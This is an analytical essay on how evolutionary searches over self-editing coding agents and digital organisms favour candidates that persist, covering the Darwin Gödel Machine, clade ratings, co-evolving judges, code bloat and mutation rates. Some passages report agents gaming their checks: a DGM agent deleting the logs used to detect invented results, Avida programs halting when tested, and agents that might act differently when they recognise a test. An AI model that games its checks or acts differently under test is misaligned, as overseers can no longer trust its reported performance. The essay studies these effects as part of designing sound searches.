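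The original rules kept the best agent in 15 of the 16 groups, and the stricter rule kept it in six. But the original rules kept all four agents in 13 groups, so they were certain to keep the best one there. The stricter rule always kept the starting agent, which was the best in three groups. In the 13 groups where an evolved agent was best, the stricter rule kept seven evolved agents in total, three of which were the best in their group. Picking the same number at random would have found 2.3 on average. With only two runs per task as evidence, the stricter rule mainly discarded good agents.

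*DarwinX* (2026) uses a strict rule, under which a child can become a parent only if it keeps its parent's abilities in repeated tests. The paper also warns that too strict a rule can stop a lineage from changing before useful variants appear. Keeping more agents avoids this problem but leaves more of the selection to the rule for choosing parents, which has the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found.

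Wang and colleagues also built a revised version of A-Evolve, which did better than the original in all four settings, with one run in each. Among other changes, it adds rules for equal scores. When possible parents tie, it picks the one that has lost the ability to solve the fewest of the tasks the starting agent could solve. A child that only equals its parent's score is kept if it is cheaper to run. These rules let the designer influence the choice between candidates with equal scores, where persistence pressure can have the most effect.

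## Coding agents that write their own successors

To enter the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, a new agent must show that it can still edit a codebase, but it doesn't have to outscore other agents. Agents reproduce by rewriting their own code, so this requirement makes the ability to reproduce a condition of survival, as it was for Tierra's programs. However, the system still scores every agent and chooses the parents.

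*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for most real changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with an archive and a set of coding tests.

### The loop and its results

Each agent is a Python scaffold around a language model that never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of the 80 iterations added one new agent in five steps:

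1. The run picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads the parent's logs from coding tasks and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces the child.
4. The run tries the child on ten coding tasks and, if it can edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
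5. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the run discards it.

Agents never leave the archive, and they cannot change the archive's rules or the way the run picks parents.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. That run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. On the full version of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Improvements included more precise editing tools and trying several solutions before choosing one. Twice in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, an agent scored lower than its parent, so a rule that admitted only agents that outscored their parents would have ended that line.

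Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. The scores below come from subsets of each benchmark.

| Version | Who edits the parent's code | Possible parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The parent | Whole archive | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed editor | The original agent | Whole archive | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
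| No archive | The parent | Newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy | The parent | Best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

The full version did best on both benchmarks. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full version on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the sizes of the gaps on SWE-bench are uncertain.

### How the parent formula treats families

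The run picks parents at random, with chances proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor rises with the score. It is 0.05 at a score of 0.2, 0.12 at 0.3, 0.27 at 0.4 and 0.5 at 0.5. The second factor shrinks as an agent has more children that can edit code. An agent that scores 0.5 and has nine such children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that scores 0.2 and has none. Zhang and colleagues included the second factor to make the run explore agents it had rarely used.

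As in HyperAgents, each child starts without its parent's reduction, so a family's total weight can grow while the parent's shrinks.

| Family of a parent that scores 0.5 | Parent's weight | Children's weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children failed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One working child that scores 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| One working child that scores 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Four working children that score 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

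The formula counts only working children, so a failed child doesn't affect the parent, but a weak working child can lower the family's total. If the parent scores 0.5, its first working child has to score above about 0.39 for that total to rise. The formula therefore favours lines whose children usually work and score nearly as well as their parents.

We can compare this advantage with that of a higher score. If every agent in a line has the same score and the same chance of producing a working child, the line's growth rate is proportional to that chance multiplied by the first factor in the formula. Suppose 51.3% of children work in one line and 32.5% in another, as in the table above. The first line's advantage is equivalent to five extra percentage points on the benchmark if both lines score 0.3, and 13 if both score 0.5.

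If each line starts with one agent that scores 0.5, a rough calculation that ignores luck gives the first line about 29 agents after 80 attempts and the second about nine. Luck in the first few draws could easily reverse that result, but the average trend favors the first line, and this is persistence pressure.

### Better breeders or better coders

The full version produced more agents that could edit code. If each percentage comes from one run of 80 new agents, the counts are 41 for the full version and 26 for each of the other two. If the agents were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But agents in the same line share most of their code and possibly its flaws, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker.

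The gap might show that selection made the agents' code easier to change safely, much as it did for the change-tolerant sorting programs. It might also just show that agents that program better break their own code less often. Zhang and colleagues give the second kind of explanation. They credit self-improvement with making agents better at generating other agents, and the archive with helping to escape dead ends.

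The fixed-editor version helps separate these explanations. It had the same archive, admission rule and parent formula as the full version, so any selection for code that tolerates changes should have operated there too. Yet only 32.5% of its new agents could edit code. The rate was the same in the version with no archive, where agents edited themselves but had barely improved. In both versions, an agent about as skilled as the original did the editing.

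I therefore think that better coding explains most of the gap.

But the percentages are averages over whole runs, so they can't rule out a small effect that built up late. To detect one, an analyst would have to compare how often equally skilled parents produce working children.

Even if selection favoured only coding skill, the formula would still reward agents that reliably produce successors. In this system, coding skill and reliable reproduction coincide because the benchmark tests the same skill that an agent needs to rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues chose coding tasks for that reason. They wanted agents that could keep producing successors, so they intended this selection.

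Agents that can edit themselves can also interfere with how the run scores them. In a separate run of 150 iterations, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop inventing results for tools they had never used. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after two changes in its lineage by removing the records used to detect invented results, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detection code was hidden from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when it was visible. The cheat raised the agent's score without meeting the designer's objective, and the agent's children would have inherited it.

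### Rating an agent by its descendants

A benchmark score measures what an agent can do now, while a run like this one also depends on what the agent's descendants will be able to do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tried to select for the second quality directly. They rate each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade rating = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

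Suppose agent A has passed five of ten tests and has no children. Agent B has passed four of ten, but each of its three children has passed six of ten. B's clade has therefore passed 22 of 40 tests, which gives B a rating of 0.55 against A's 0.5 and makes B the more promising parent, even though B itself scored lower.

The run chooses each parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the agent's rating, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The distribution is wide if the agent's clade has taken few tests, so little-tested agents can be chosen over higher-rated ones. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

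The system also separates testing agents from creating new ones. It tests one agent on one task at a time, and favours agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents.

#### What the clade rating selects for

A failed child matters more here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If B has a fourth child that fails ten tests, B's rating falls from 0.55 to 0.44, and the ratings of B's ancestors fall too. The run would probably stop testing such a child early, though, and three failures would lower B's rating only to 0.51.

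This way of allocating tests also affects whether the rating favours lines that hardly change. Suppose one agent's children all pass 55% of their tests, while half of another agent's children pass 70% and the other half pass 30%. If all the children take the same number of tests, the first line rates higher, at 0.55 against 0.50. If 70% of the second line's tests go to its better children, its rating rises to 0.58 and it overtakes the first. A run that tested every child equally would therefore select more strongly for lines that change little.

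A clade's size does not raise its rating, because the rating is an average. But every member can become a parent, so a large clade still has more candidates in parent selection.

The clade rating turns part of what would otherwise be persistence pressure into an explicit score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, producing good descendants helps a lineage as a side effect of the rules, whereas the clade rating rewards it by design. This favors any heritable trait that helps descendants do well on the tests, such as a better editing tool or code that is hard to damage.

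#### Evidence that it works

Wang, Piękos and colleagues measured how well different ratings of an agent correlated with the best score later reached among its descendants, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. They compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-improving coding agent.

| Rating used by | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
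| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results behind their ratings. The low figures for the first two systems suggest that an agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform. For the clade rating, the team left out the test results most directly tied to the outcome the rating was meant to predict, so the high figures do not come from simple double counting. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine produces more descendants from clades with high ratings, and the best of many descendants tends to beat the best of a few. That could raise its correlation even if the rating had no special predictive power.

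Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231. A longer Huxley-Gödel Machine run on the full set of 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

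#### Traits that cross between lines

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade rating but changes how agents produce children. When an agent fails a task that an agent from another line has solved, it can study the other agent's record of the task and adapt what worked. It writes the feature into its own code, and the resulting child belongs to its own line.

A feature can therefore spread through borrowing even if the line that invented it dies out. In the Price equation, this borrowing appears in the term for copies that differ from the original, because the agent that supplied the idea gets no extra offspring. Measuring selection only by counting descendants would miss it.

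*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that its new method raised the Polyglot score of agents built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. It also lists scores on the 60 SWE-bench tasks of 78.3% for the new method and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The systems used different language models, so the gap between these two scores doesn't show how much the search methods improved.

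### Agents that can edit the search

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the overlap between coding skill and skill at self-editing. Other tasks lack this overlap, so an agent that reviews papers well may be bad at improving paper-reviewing agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put two parts in each agent's program, one that does the task and one that rewrites agents. The second part can rewrite both itself and the first. The November 2026 study of evolved agents included this system, under the name HyperAgents, as one of its four methods.

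#### Breeding skill apart from task skill

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved agents to review papers and design rewards for training robots. They then picked one agent from each of five runs to transfer to the new task of grading solutions to mathematics problems. They chose the agents whose descendants had improved on them most, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations.

The chosen agents scored zero at grading. But when the team kept the rewriting part fixed and let it produce new graders for 50 iterations, the best graders reached a median accuracy of 0.63. Transferring only the rewriting part gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for only the task part. The original rewriting part produced no improvement.

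This is the clearest evidence in this family of systems that an agent can be good at producing successors while being useless at the task. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the untrained agents scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, and the transferred parts could raise scores partly by fixing that. Still, the result shows that skill at producing successors can be inherited separately from skill at the task, so a run could also select for it separately.

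#### A moving midpoint

In the main experiments, agents could edit their prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The tests, the language model and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. That rule was almost the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that it replaced the constant 0.5 in the formula with the average of the three best scores in the archive.

This small change has a large effect once scores are high. With the midpoint fixed at 0.5, an agent that scores 0.9 gets only 3% more weight than one that scores 0.8. A line whose children work 60% of the time would have a 20% advantage over one whose children work 50% of the time, so producing working children reliably would matter far more than the score. If the midpoint has moved up to 0.9, the better scorer gets 86% more weight. The moving midpoint keeps the score relevant, which leaves less room for persistence pressure.

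#### When agents choose the parents

In a further experiment, the rule for choosing parents was part of the agents' own code. The newest agent in the archive applied its version of the rule, and the agents it picked produced the next children. Every run started with a rule that chose parents at random.

Agents in all five runs soon replaced random choice with rules that favored high scores and gave a bonus to agents with few children. Later versions added bonuses for recent agents and top performers. The median test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the handmade rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

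The set-up creates a new way for selection to favor persistence. A child inherits its parent's rule and, as the newest agent, uses it to pick the next parent. A rule therefore stays in use as long as it picks agents that carry it, and is otherwise replaced by the chosen agent's rule. Suppose one rule picks its own carriers nine times out of ten and a rival picks at random. Even if the two always score the same, about 90% of new agents will eventually carry the first rule.

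A selection rule can spread by favouring the agents that carry it, even if nobody designed it to. A bonus for recent agents, for example, favours the newest one, which carries the current rule. The agents may well have added that bonus because it is a sensible way to search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that agents readily rewrite the rule, but they did not examine whether rules spread by favouring their carriers. This spread is a prediction based on how the loop works.

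### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test, so a run needs a judge. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the judges evolve too. One shared codebase contains the agents that do tasks, the agents that evaluate them, and an agent that rewrites both. The run selects parents by the clade rating.

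If candidates could freely change their own judge, a line could prosper by producing a lenient one. The system limits this in three ways:

- One evaluator judges every agent during a period called an epoch, and nobody can change it until the epoch ends.
- A challenger replaces it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
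- After a replacement, the run erases the results that depended on the old evaluator.

When two evaluators score equally, the one already in place stays. This favours whichever came first, but it doesn't favour any particular inheritable feature.

Without the erasure, agents would keep credit they had earned from a judge that is no longer in use. When Iacob and colleagues skipped this step, replacing the judge hardly changed the agents' ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between old and new. With erasure, the ranking changed much more and never returned to the old order.

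The best line of paper-writing agents survived the replacement of its evaluator. Iacob and colleagues interpret this as a strong line continuing to improve under stricter judges. That is plausible, but its early lead may also have helped, because the run had concentrated its tests on a few lines and kept the results that did not depend on the old evaluator. Comparing it with equally good lines that had been tested less would show whether the early lead helped.

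On DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. The gain on Polyglot was smaller, from 69.9% to 71.7%. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted changes affected code that the coder and the reviewer shared. Shared code lets one improvement help both, but it could also cause both to miss the same errors.

The fixed examples do not catch every kind of leniency. A reviewer evolved by the older method accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. It judged about 80% of the fixed examples correctly, slightly fewer than the best lenient reviewer did.

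## Traits that protect a candidate from being changed

A run can favour candidates that are hard to damage, even when it uses a fixed score and makes every copy itself. Most changes to a working program either do nothing or make it worse, and the run discards many of the worse children. If a candidate's children usually escape damage, its descendants therefore become more common, as happened with the change-tolerant sorting programs. Extra code that absorbs changes, a low mutation rate, or code that still works after a change can protect a candidate in this way.

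### Inactive code that absorbs damage

Genetic programming evolves programs, often by crossover, which swaps blocks of code between two parents. The programs tend to grow much longer than necessary, which practitioners call bloat. Much of the extra code is inactive, meaning it doesn't affect the program's test results. For example, a program might add x − x to its answer or contain a block that runs only if 2 is less than 1.

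If crossover strikes at random, inactive code makes it less likely to hit anything useful. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, expressed this advantage as an "effective fitness":

f_e = f − p_c × f × (C_e/C_a) × p_d

- f is the program's score, with higher scores better.
- p_c is the probability that the run applies crossover to a copy of the program.
- C_e is the length of the active code and C_a the total length, so C_e/C_a is the chance that crossover hits active code.
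- p_d is the probability that crossover in active code lowers the score.
- f_e is what remains of the score after subtracting the expected damage.

If the run picks parents in proportion to their scores, a program's expected share of the next population is roughly its current share multiplied by f_e and divided by the average score. Suppose p_c is 0.9 and p_d is 0.8.

| Program | Score | Active length | Total length | Effective fitness |
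|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50 | 100 | 6.4 |
| With 100 inactive instructions added | 10 | 50 | 200 | 8.2 |
| With 30 useful instructions removed | 9 | 20 | 70 | 7.1 |

The second program has the same score as the first but spreads 28% faster, which is persistence pressure in favour of inactive code. The third has a lower score than the first but also spreads faster than it, because it has less to damage. Nordin and Banzhaf point out that a lower-scoring program can spread faster in this way, and call this undesirable in most cases.

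They tested the idea by evolving arithmetic programs to match ten points on a polynomial. To measure active length, they replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checked whether the outputs changed. Total length eventually grew exponentially while active length stayed small. Crossover did less damage after about generation 15, as the share of inactive instructions rose.

The pressure to shorten active code can help the designer. If the tests cover the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a program that multiplies the input by itself has less active code for changes to damage than one that lists the four answers, and it also works for other numbers. But code that is inactive in the tests may be active on other inputs. Nordin and Banzhaf give the example of a program that squares any number below four and returns zero for the rest. It gets a perfect score on these tests, so removing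 the faulty part would not improve its score.

#### Other explanations of code growth

Researchers have proposed several other causes of bloat, which *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) and *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) review:

- **Removal bias.** In tree-shaped programs, inactive code tends to be near the tips. A harmless swap there removes a small branch but can insert a large one.
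- **Depth of change.** Changes deep inside a tree usually have smaller effects, and large trees have more deep places to change.
- **Crossover bias.** Crossover leaves the average size the same but produces many tiny programs. These score badly, so selection removes them and the average size rises.
- **The search space.** There are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so a search is more likely to come across a long one.

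The depth explanation is another form of protection, whereas crossover bias is ordinary selection by score. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter Tackett found in 1994 that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and did not occur when the run ignored scores. This shows that selection matters, but it does little to distinguish these explanations, because most of them involve selection.

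In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) tested protection more directly. The candidates were simulated foragers that reproduced when their programs and surroundings allowed, with no outside score to select them. Under certain settings, they ran only their first two instructions before dying, so any later instructions were inactive. A two-instruction program dominated at first. After 20,000 generations, longer programs with the same first two instructions began to replace it.

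Mutation changed one random place in about one in 30 newborn programs. In a program of two instructions, the change always hit working code. In a program of 27, the maximum length, it would hit working code about 7% of the time. When Stevenson gave every instruction its own chance of mutating, the longer programs lost their advantage. This is good evidence that extra code protected programs in that system, although Stevenson illustrates it with one representative run under each rule. Under other settings, the foragers had to run their extra code, which used up their limited steps, and selection kept programs from bloating.

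### Mutation rates that fall too low

Designers sometimes let each candidate inherit its own mutation rate, hoping evolution will find a good one. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested this in Avida, with 3,600 programs of 100 instructions each and rewards for up to 77 logic operations. They first ran populations for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed rates, with 50 runs per rate. The best results came at about 4.6 mutations per copy, which leaves only about one copy in 100 exact.

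They then let the mutation rate evolve. Each program passed its rate to its offspring, with a small random change half the time. Populations that started at 0.001 or 10 mutations per copy all ended far below 4.6, the best fixed rate, though those that started at 10 passed through it on the way down. On a scale where each point is a tenfold increase, final fitness averaged 14.5 at the best fixed rate, 4.6 in the populations that started high and 1.2 in those that started low.

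To find out why, Clune and colleagues ran competitions between programs that were identical except for their mutation rates. In all 50 trials, programs that never mutated, and so could not improve, drove those with the best long-term rate extinct within 40 generations. Harmful mutations reduce fitness immediately, while a useful one may take a long time to appear. The wait is especially long if an improvement needs several changes and the first ones do harm, which is known as a fitness valley.

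A second experiment tested this explanation in a much simpler set-up where the system did the copying. Each candidate was a string of ten letters, and its fitness depended only on its numbers of As and Bs. The environment alternated between two seasons with different scoring rules, so candidates always had something to adapt to. With no fitness valley, or a narrow one, the evolved mutation rates were close to the best. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually by orders of magnitude. Low rates also reinforce themselves, because they delay the next improvement further.

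Clune and colleagues tested the effect of waiting to cross a fitness valley by starting one candidate on the far side. It had the best long-term mutation rate, 0.24 mutations per copy, while its competitors had a rate of 0.06. Its type took over in 242 of 250 trials, compared with 149 when all candidates started on the near side.

Inherited mutation rates do not always fall. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which larger changes became dominant when the environment shifted faster or further. Whether selection favors protection seems to depend on how soon a large change can bring a benefit.

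### Sturdy programs that beat faster ones

Protection from change can help a program spread more than fast reproduction does. If one program makes ten copies in the time a better-protected one makes five, which program spreads more depends on how many of each one's copies still work.

| Mutation | Working copies of the fast program | Working copies of the sturdy program |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10% of 10, or 1 | 40% of 5, or 2 |
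| Light | 90% of 10, or 9 | 98% of 5, or 4.9 |

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) also expresses a strain's growth rate as its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that are viable. In one example, a strain copies 10% faster than its rival but loses offspring to mutation at twice the rate. The faster strain falls behind once copies average more than about 0.48 mutations each.

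They also review an experiment that Wilke, Adami and others published in 2001. The team evolved 40 strains of self-copying programs for 1,000 generations, each in two environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the strain from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 50% faster than its counterpart, and in two of those it was more than ten times as fast. When the two strains in each of these 12 pairs competed directly, the faster one won every time at low mutation rates and lost every time at high ones. In Caltech's account, Wilke describes this as a trade-off between replication speed and robustness.

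Digital organisms become more robust at high mutation rates even when their length is fixed, so they do not need extra inactive code to do so, but they usually copy themselves more slowly as a result. Wilke and Adami did not understand well how this happens, but suggested that the programs recode their instructions in a more fault-tolerant way, which can involve redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that after adaptation to a high mutation rate, up to 30% of mutations in many cases had no effect.

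When the run itself makes the copies, a high score can substitute for fast copying. Suppose the run picks a high scorer as a parent ten times and a sturdier candidate with a lower score five times. With heavy mutation, the high scorer leaves one working child and the sturdier candidate leaves two, as in the table. If the run also keeps both parents, the high scorer's line has two members and the sturdier line has three, so the sturdier line still gains, but more slowly. Lines that reliably produce working children can gain in a similar way in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because those children can become parents too, although each child lowers its parent's chance of being picked again.

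### When a language model makes the changes

Random crossover can change any part of a program, but a language model selects its edits based on the program's text. Inactive lines are therefore unlikely to protect the rest of the program in the way Nordin and Banzhaf's formula describes. A feature's survival depends on whether the model changes it and, if so, whether the child still works.

#### Small edits and longer code

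Small and repetitive edits are common in runs that use language models. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs across four systems and 16 tasks. The most frequent type of edit adjusted numerical settings, although replacing a core part of the algorithm was more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the runs, but that is weak evidence of selection because the stock of deleted lines also grows during a run.

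The same habits appear without any selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models alter a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They compared the programs' structures, ignoring details such as an instruction's direction (left or right). In 87% of the 150 chains of edits, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures. Random mutation of the same starting programs produced about 143 per chain.

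When Gurkan and colleagues asked the models for "a small mutation", the chains averaged 1.7 structures, but when they asked for "exploratory modifications", the average was 140. Some of the seven models they tested also explored much more than others. The programs were in a small artificial language, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary code. Still, the experiment shows that a run full of trivial edits is not evidence that selection favoured them.

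Designers sometimes instruct the model to make small edits. One prompt in *LEVI* (2026), an evolutionary search system, calls for "SURGICAL changes" of at most 5 to 20 lines per block.

Code growth also occurs, though its extent varies. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, the best program typically ended up 1.33 times its starting length on mathematics tasks and close to its starting length on programming-contest tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*LLM-Meta-SR*, 2025) observed growth when a language model evolved selection rules, and attributed it to the model's tendency to write overly long or intricate code. Van Stein and Kotthoff (*Code Evolution Graphs*, 2025) found that models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the added complexity sometimes makes the code perform worse. These findings don't show that the extra code spreads because it protects the rest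 of the program.

#### Code and instructions that the model leaves alone

Selection may make code harder for a language model to alter, but this is still a conjecture. Being hard to alter could also either help or hurt a program's lineage. If the program breaks whenever the model edits it, and the run discards the broken children, fewer of its descendants survive. But if the model finds the program confusing and changes only a comment, the child works as well as its parent and can stay in the run.

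Retries could make fragile code less harmful to its lineage. Gurkan and colleagues, for example, prompted the model again, up to five times, if it returned an invalid program. With retries, a fragile section can cause several failed attempts and its lineage can still produce a child. The model may have left that section alone in the attempt that finally works, and the section would then persist unchanged, whether or not it was useful.

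Another conjecture is that text in a candidate's prompt could persist by instructing the model to preserve it. Suppose the prompt contains the line "keep these rules word for word in any revision". If the model obeys, every descendant inherits the line. This only prevents the line from disappearing. To spread through the population, it would also have to give its carriers more surviving descendants, perhaps by preventing harmful rewrites of the rest of the prompt.

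Li and colleagues found that when GEPA used more tests per decision, it accepted fewer rewrites that had lost a tracked piece of a prompt or program. This is the closest evidence for protective traits, but it shows that selection removed damaged rewrites, not that candidates evolved a feature that resists editing.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Mutation rates set by the run

A candidate cannot evolve a lower mutation rate if the run sets the rate. Clune and colleagues conclude that high fixed rates will often do better than inherited ones on complex problems. However, the right rate depends on the problem, and finding it takes extra runs. A high rate also strengthens selection for code that tolerates mutation, as in the competitions between fast and sturdy strains.

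When a language model edits the program, the prompt can specify how much to change. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models for the Efficient Evolution* (2024) tried increasingly strict prompts that told the model to change only x% of the code. *Optimizing Photonic Structures with Large Language Model Driven Algorithm Discovery* (2025) drew x at random from a distribution that occasionally gives very large values, so most edits were small but a few were large. Its printed prompt contains a formula that allows at most one changed line, presumably because someone wrote "min" instead of "max". Designers should therefore measure the actual edits rather than assume the model made the change they intended.

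Stevenson's remedy is to give every instruction its own chance of mutating. Inactive code then no longer protects a program, but long programs are at a disadvantage even when they need all their code. At a rate of 1% per instruction, mutation changes at least one active instruction 39% of the time in a program with 50 active instructions and 87% of the time in one with 200.

#### A minimum size of change

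A run can also reject children that are nearly identical to existing candidates. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) converts the editable part of each program into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compares that list with those of the programs in the archive. If the closest match is too similar, a second language model checks whether the new program is meaningfully different. This prevents a lineage from growing through trivial copies, but takes extra computation. A child could still pass if it differs only in code that has no effect, so comparing what the programs do as well would be safer.

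This rule can also reject useful small edits. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, changes to numerical settings were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. But tuning these settings may not require evolution. When the team took 15 programs from partway through runs and tuned their settings with a standard optimisation method, 13 matched or beat the final best score of their run within 24 evaluations. A designer could therefore require larger edits during the search and tune the numbers separately.

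ShinkaEvolve also uses markers to show which code the model must leave unchanged. This is a reasonable way to protect code such as a test harness, but the run should control the markers, because candidates that could add or move them could exempt their own code from variation.

#### Length penalties

The simplest penalty lowers a candidate's score in proportion to its total length. When Nordin and Banzhaf tried a moderate one, the inactive code disappeared completely after some generations, but the run no longer reached the best solution. They suggest varying the penalty, for instance by increasing it towards the end of the run. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites earlier work in which deleting inactive code every generation significantly reduced performance, supposedly because it left useful code more exposed to crossover.

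A gentler rule, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe in their survey of selection methods, prefers the shorter program only when scores are equal. It never sacrifices score for length, and it selects against inactive code in the cases where the score cannot. But it does nothing when a longer program has a slightly higher score, even if the difference is noise. Controlling length also doesn't stop selection for other kinds of protection, since digital organisms became sturdier even when their length could not change.

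## When candidates respond to the test that decides their survival

A candidate can also avoid removal by behaving differently while the run is testing it. The best-known case comes from Avida, where Charles Ofria was studying how programs withstand high mutation rates. He wanted to separate their robustness to mutation from the speed they gain by performing rewarded tasks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he therefore tried to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster.

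### The Avida programs that halted under test

Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and ran the mutant in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest, so copying speeds should never have risen.

Replication rates held steady at first and then began to climb. Ofria eventually found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they read those numbers, so the test measured no improvement and let them through. In the population, where the inputs varied, the same programs performed the rewarded tasks and copied themselves quickly.

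Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs that programs received in the population. This helped, but speeds kept rising because programs evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. A program with a 50% chance of performing a task could pass the test by not performing it there, then perform it in the population and outpace its ancestors.

The method that finally worked tracked copying speeds along each lineage and, during the run, deleted any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. It based each deletion on the lineage's record instead of one trial in a separate environment.

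This is one researcher's account, with no count of how many runs produced this behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often such behaviour evolves. It is better evidence of the cause, since changing the inputs weakened the effect.

### What selection needs

Suppose performing a task doubles a program's copying speed, and the test deletes any mutant that performs the task. A program that never performs it survives but copies itself at the ordinary speed, while one that always performs it is deleted. A program that performs the task except when it reads the numbers used in the test survives and copies itself at double speed, so its descendants take over the population.

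A program can evolve to behave differently under test through random mutation, without foresight or any concept of a test. The mutation only has to make the program's behaviour depend on some consistent difference between the test and normal running. The test then helps the trait spread by deleting the fast programs that behave the same way in both. Ofria's programs used the input numbers, and the polynomial solvers that halted early used a processor register that the test happened to set. For an agent built on a language model, the cue could be a folder name or an implausibly tidy set of files.

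Ofria's test deleted the fastest copiers, whereas most runs delete the worst scorers, but the same reasoning applies to both, and to safety screening inside a run. If a designer deletes every agent that tries to copy itself during a test, agents that copy themselves only outside the test can survive. Unless copying gives them some advantage, though, they won't spread at the expense of agents that never copy themselves.

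In some runs, this cannot happen. The ten sorting programs described at the start run only while they are being scored, so behaving differently at other times cannot earn them more copies. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine run both when they solve benchmark tasks and when they rewrite their own code. An agent could easily tell these two situations apart, and its behaviour in both affects how many descendants it leaves.

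### When an outer loop rewards what the learners ignore

A candidate can also do well on a test by changing the test conditions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how adding an evolutionary loop can produce this behaviour in learners that would not otherwise show it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its readers or by making them easier to predict.

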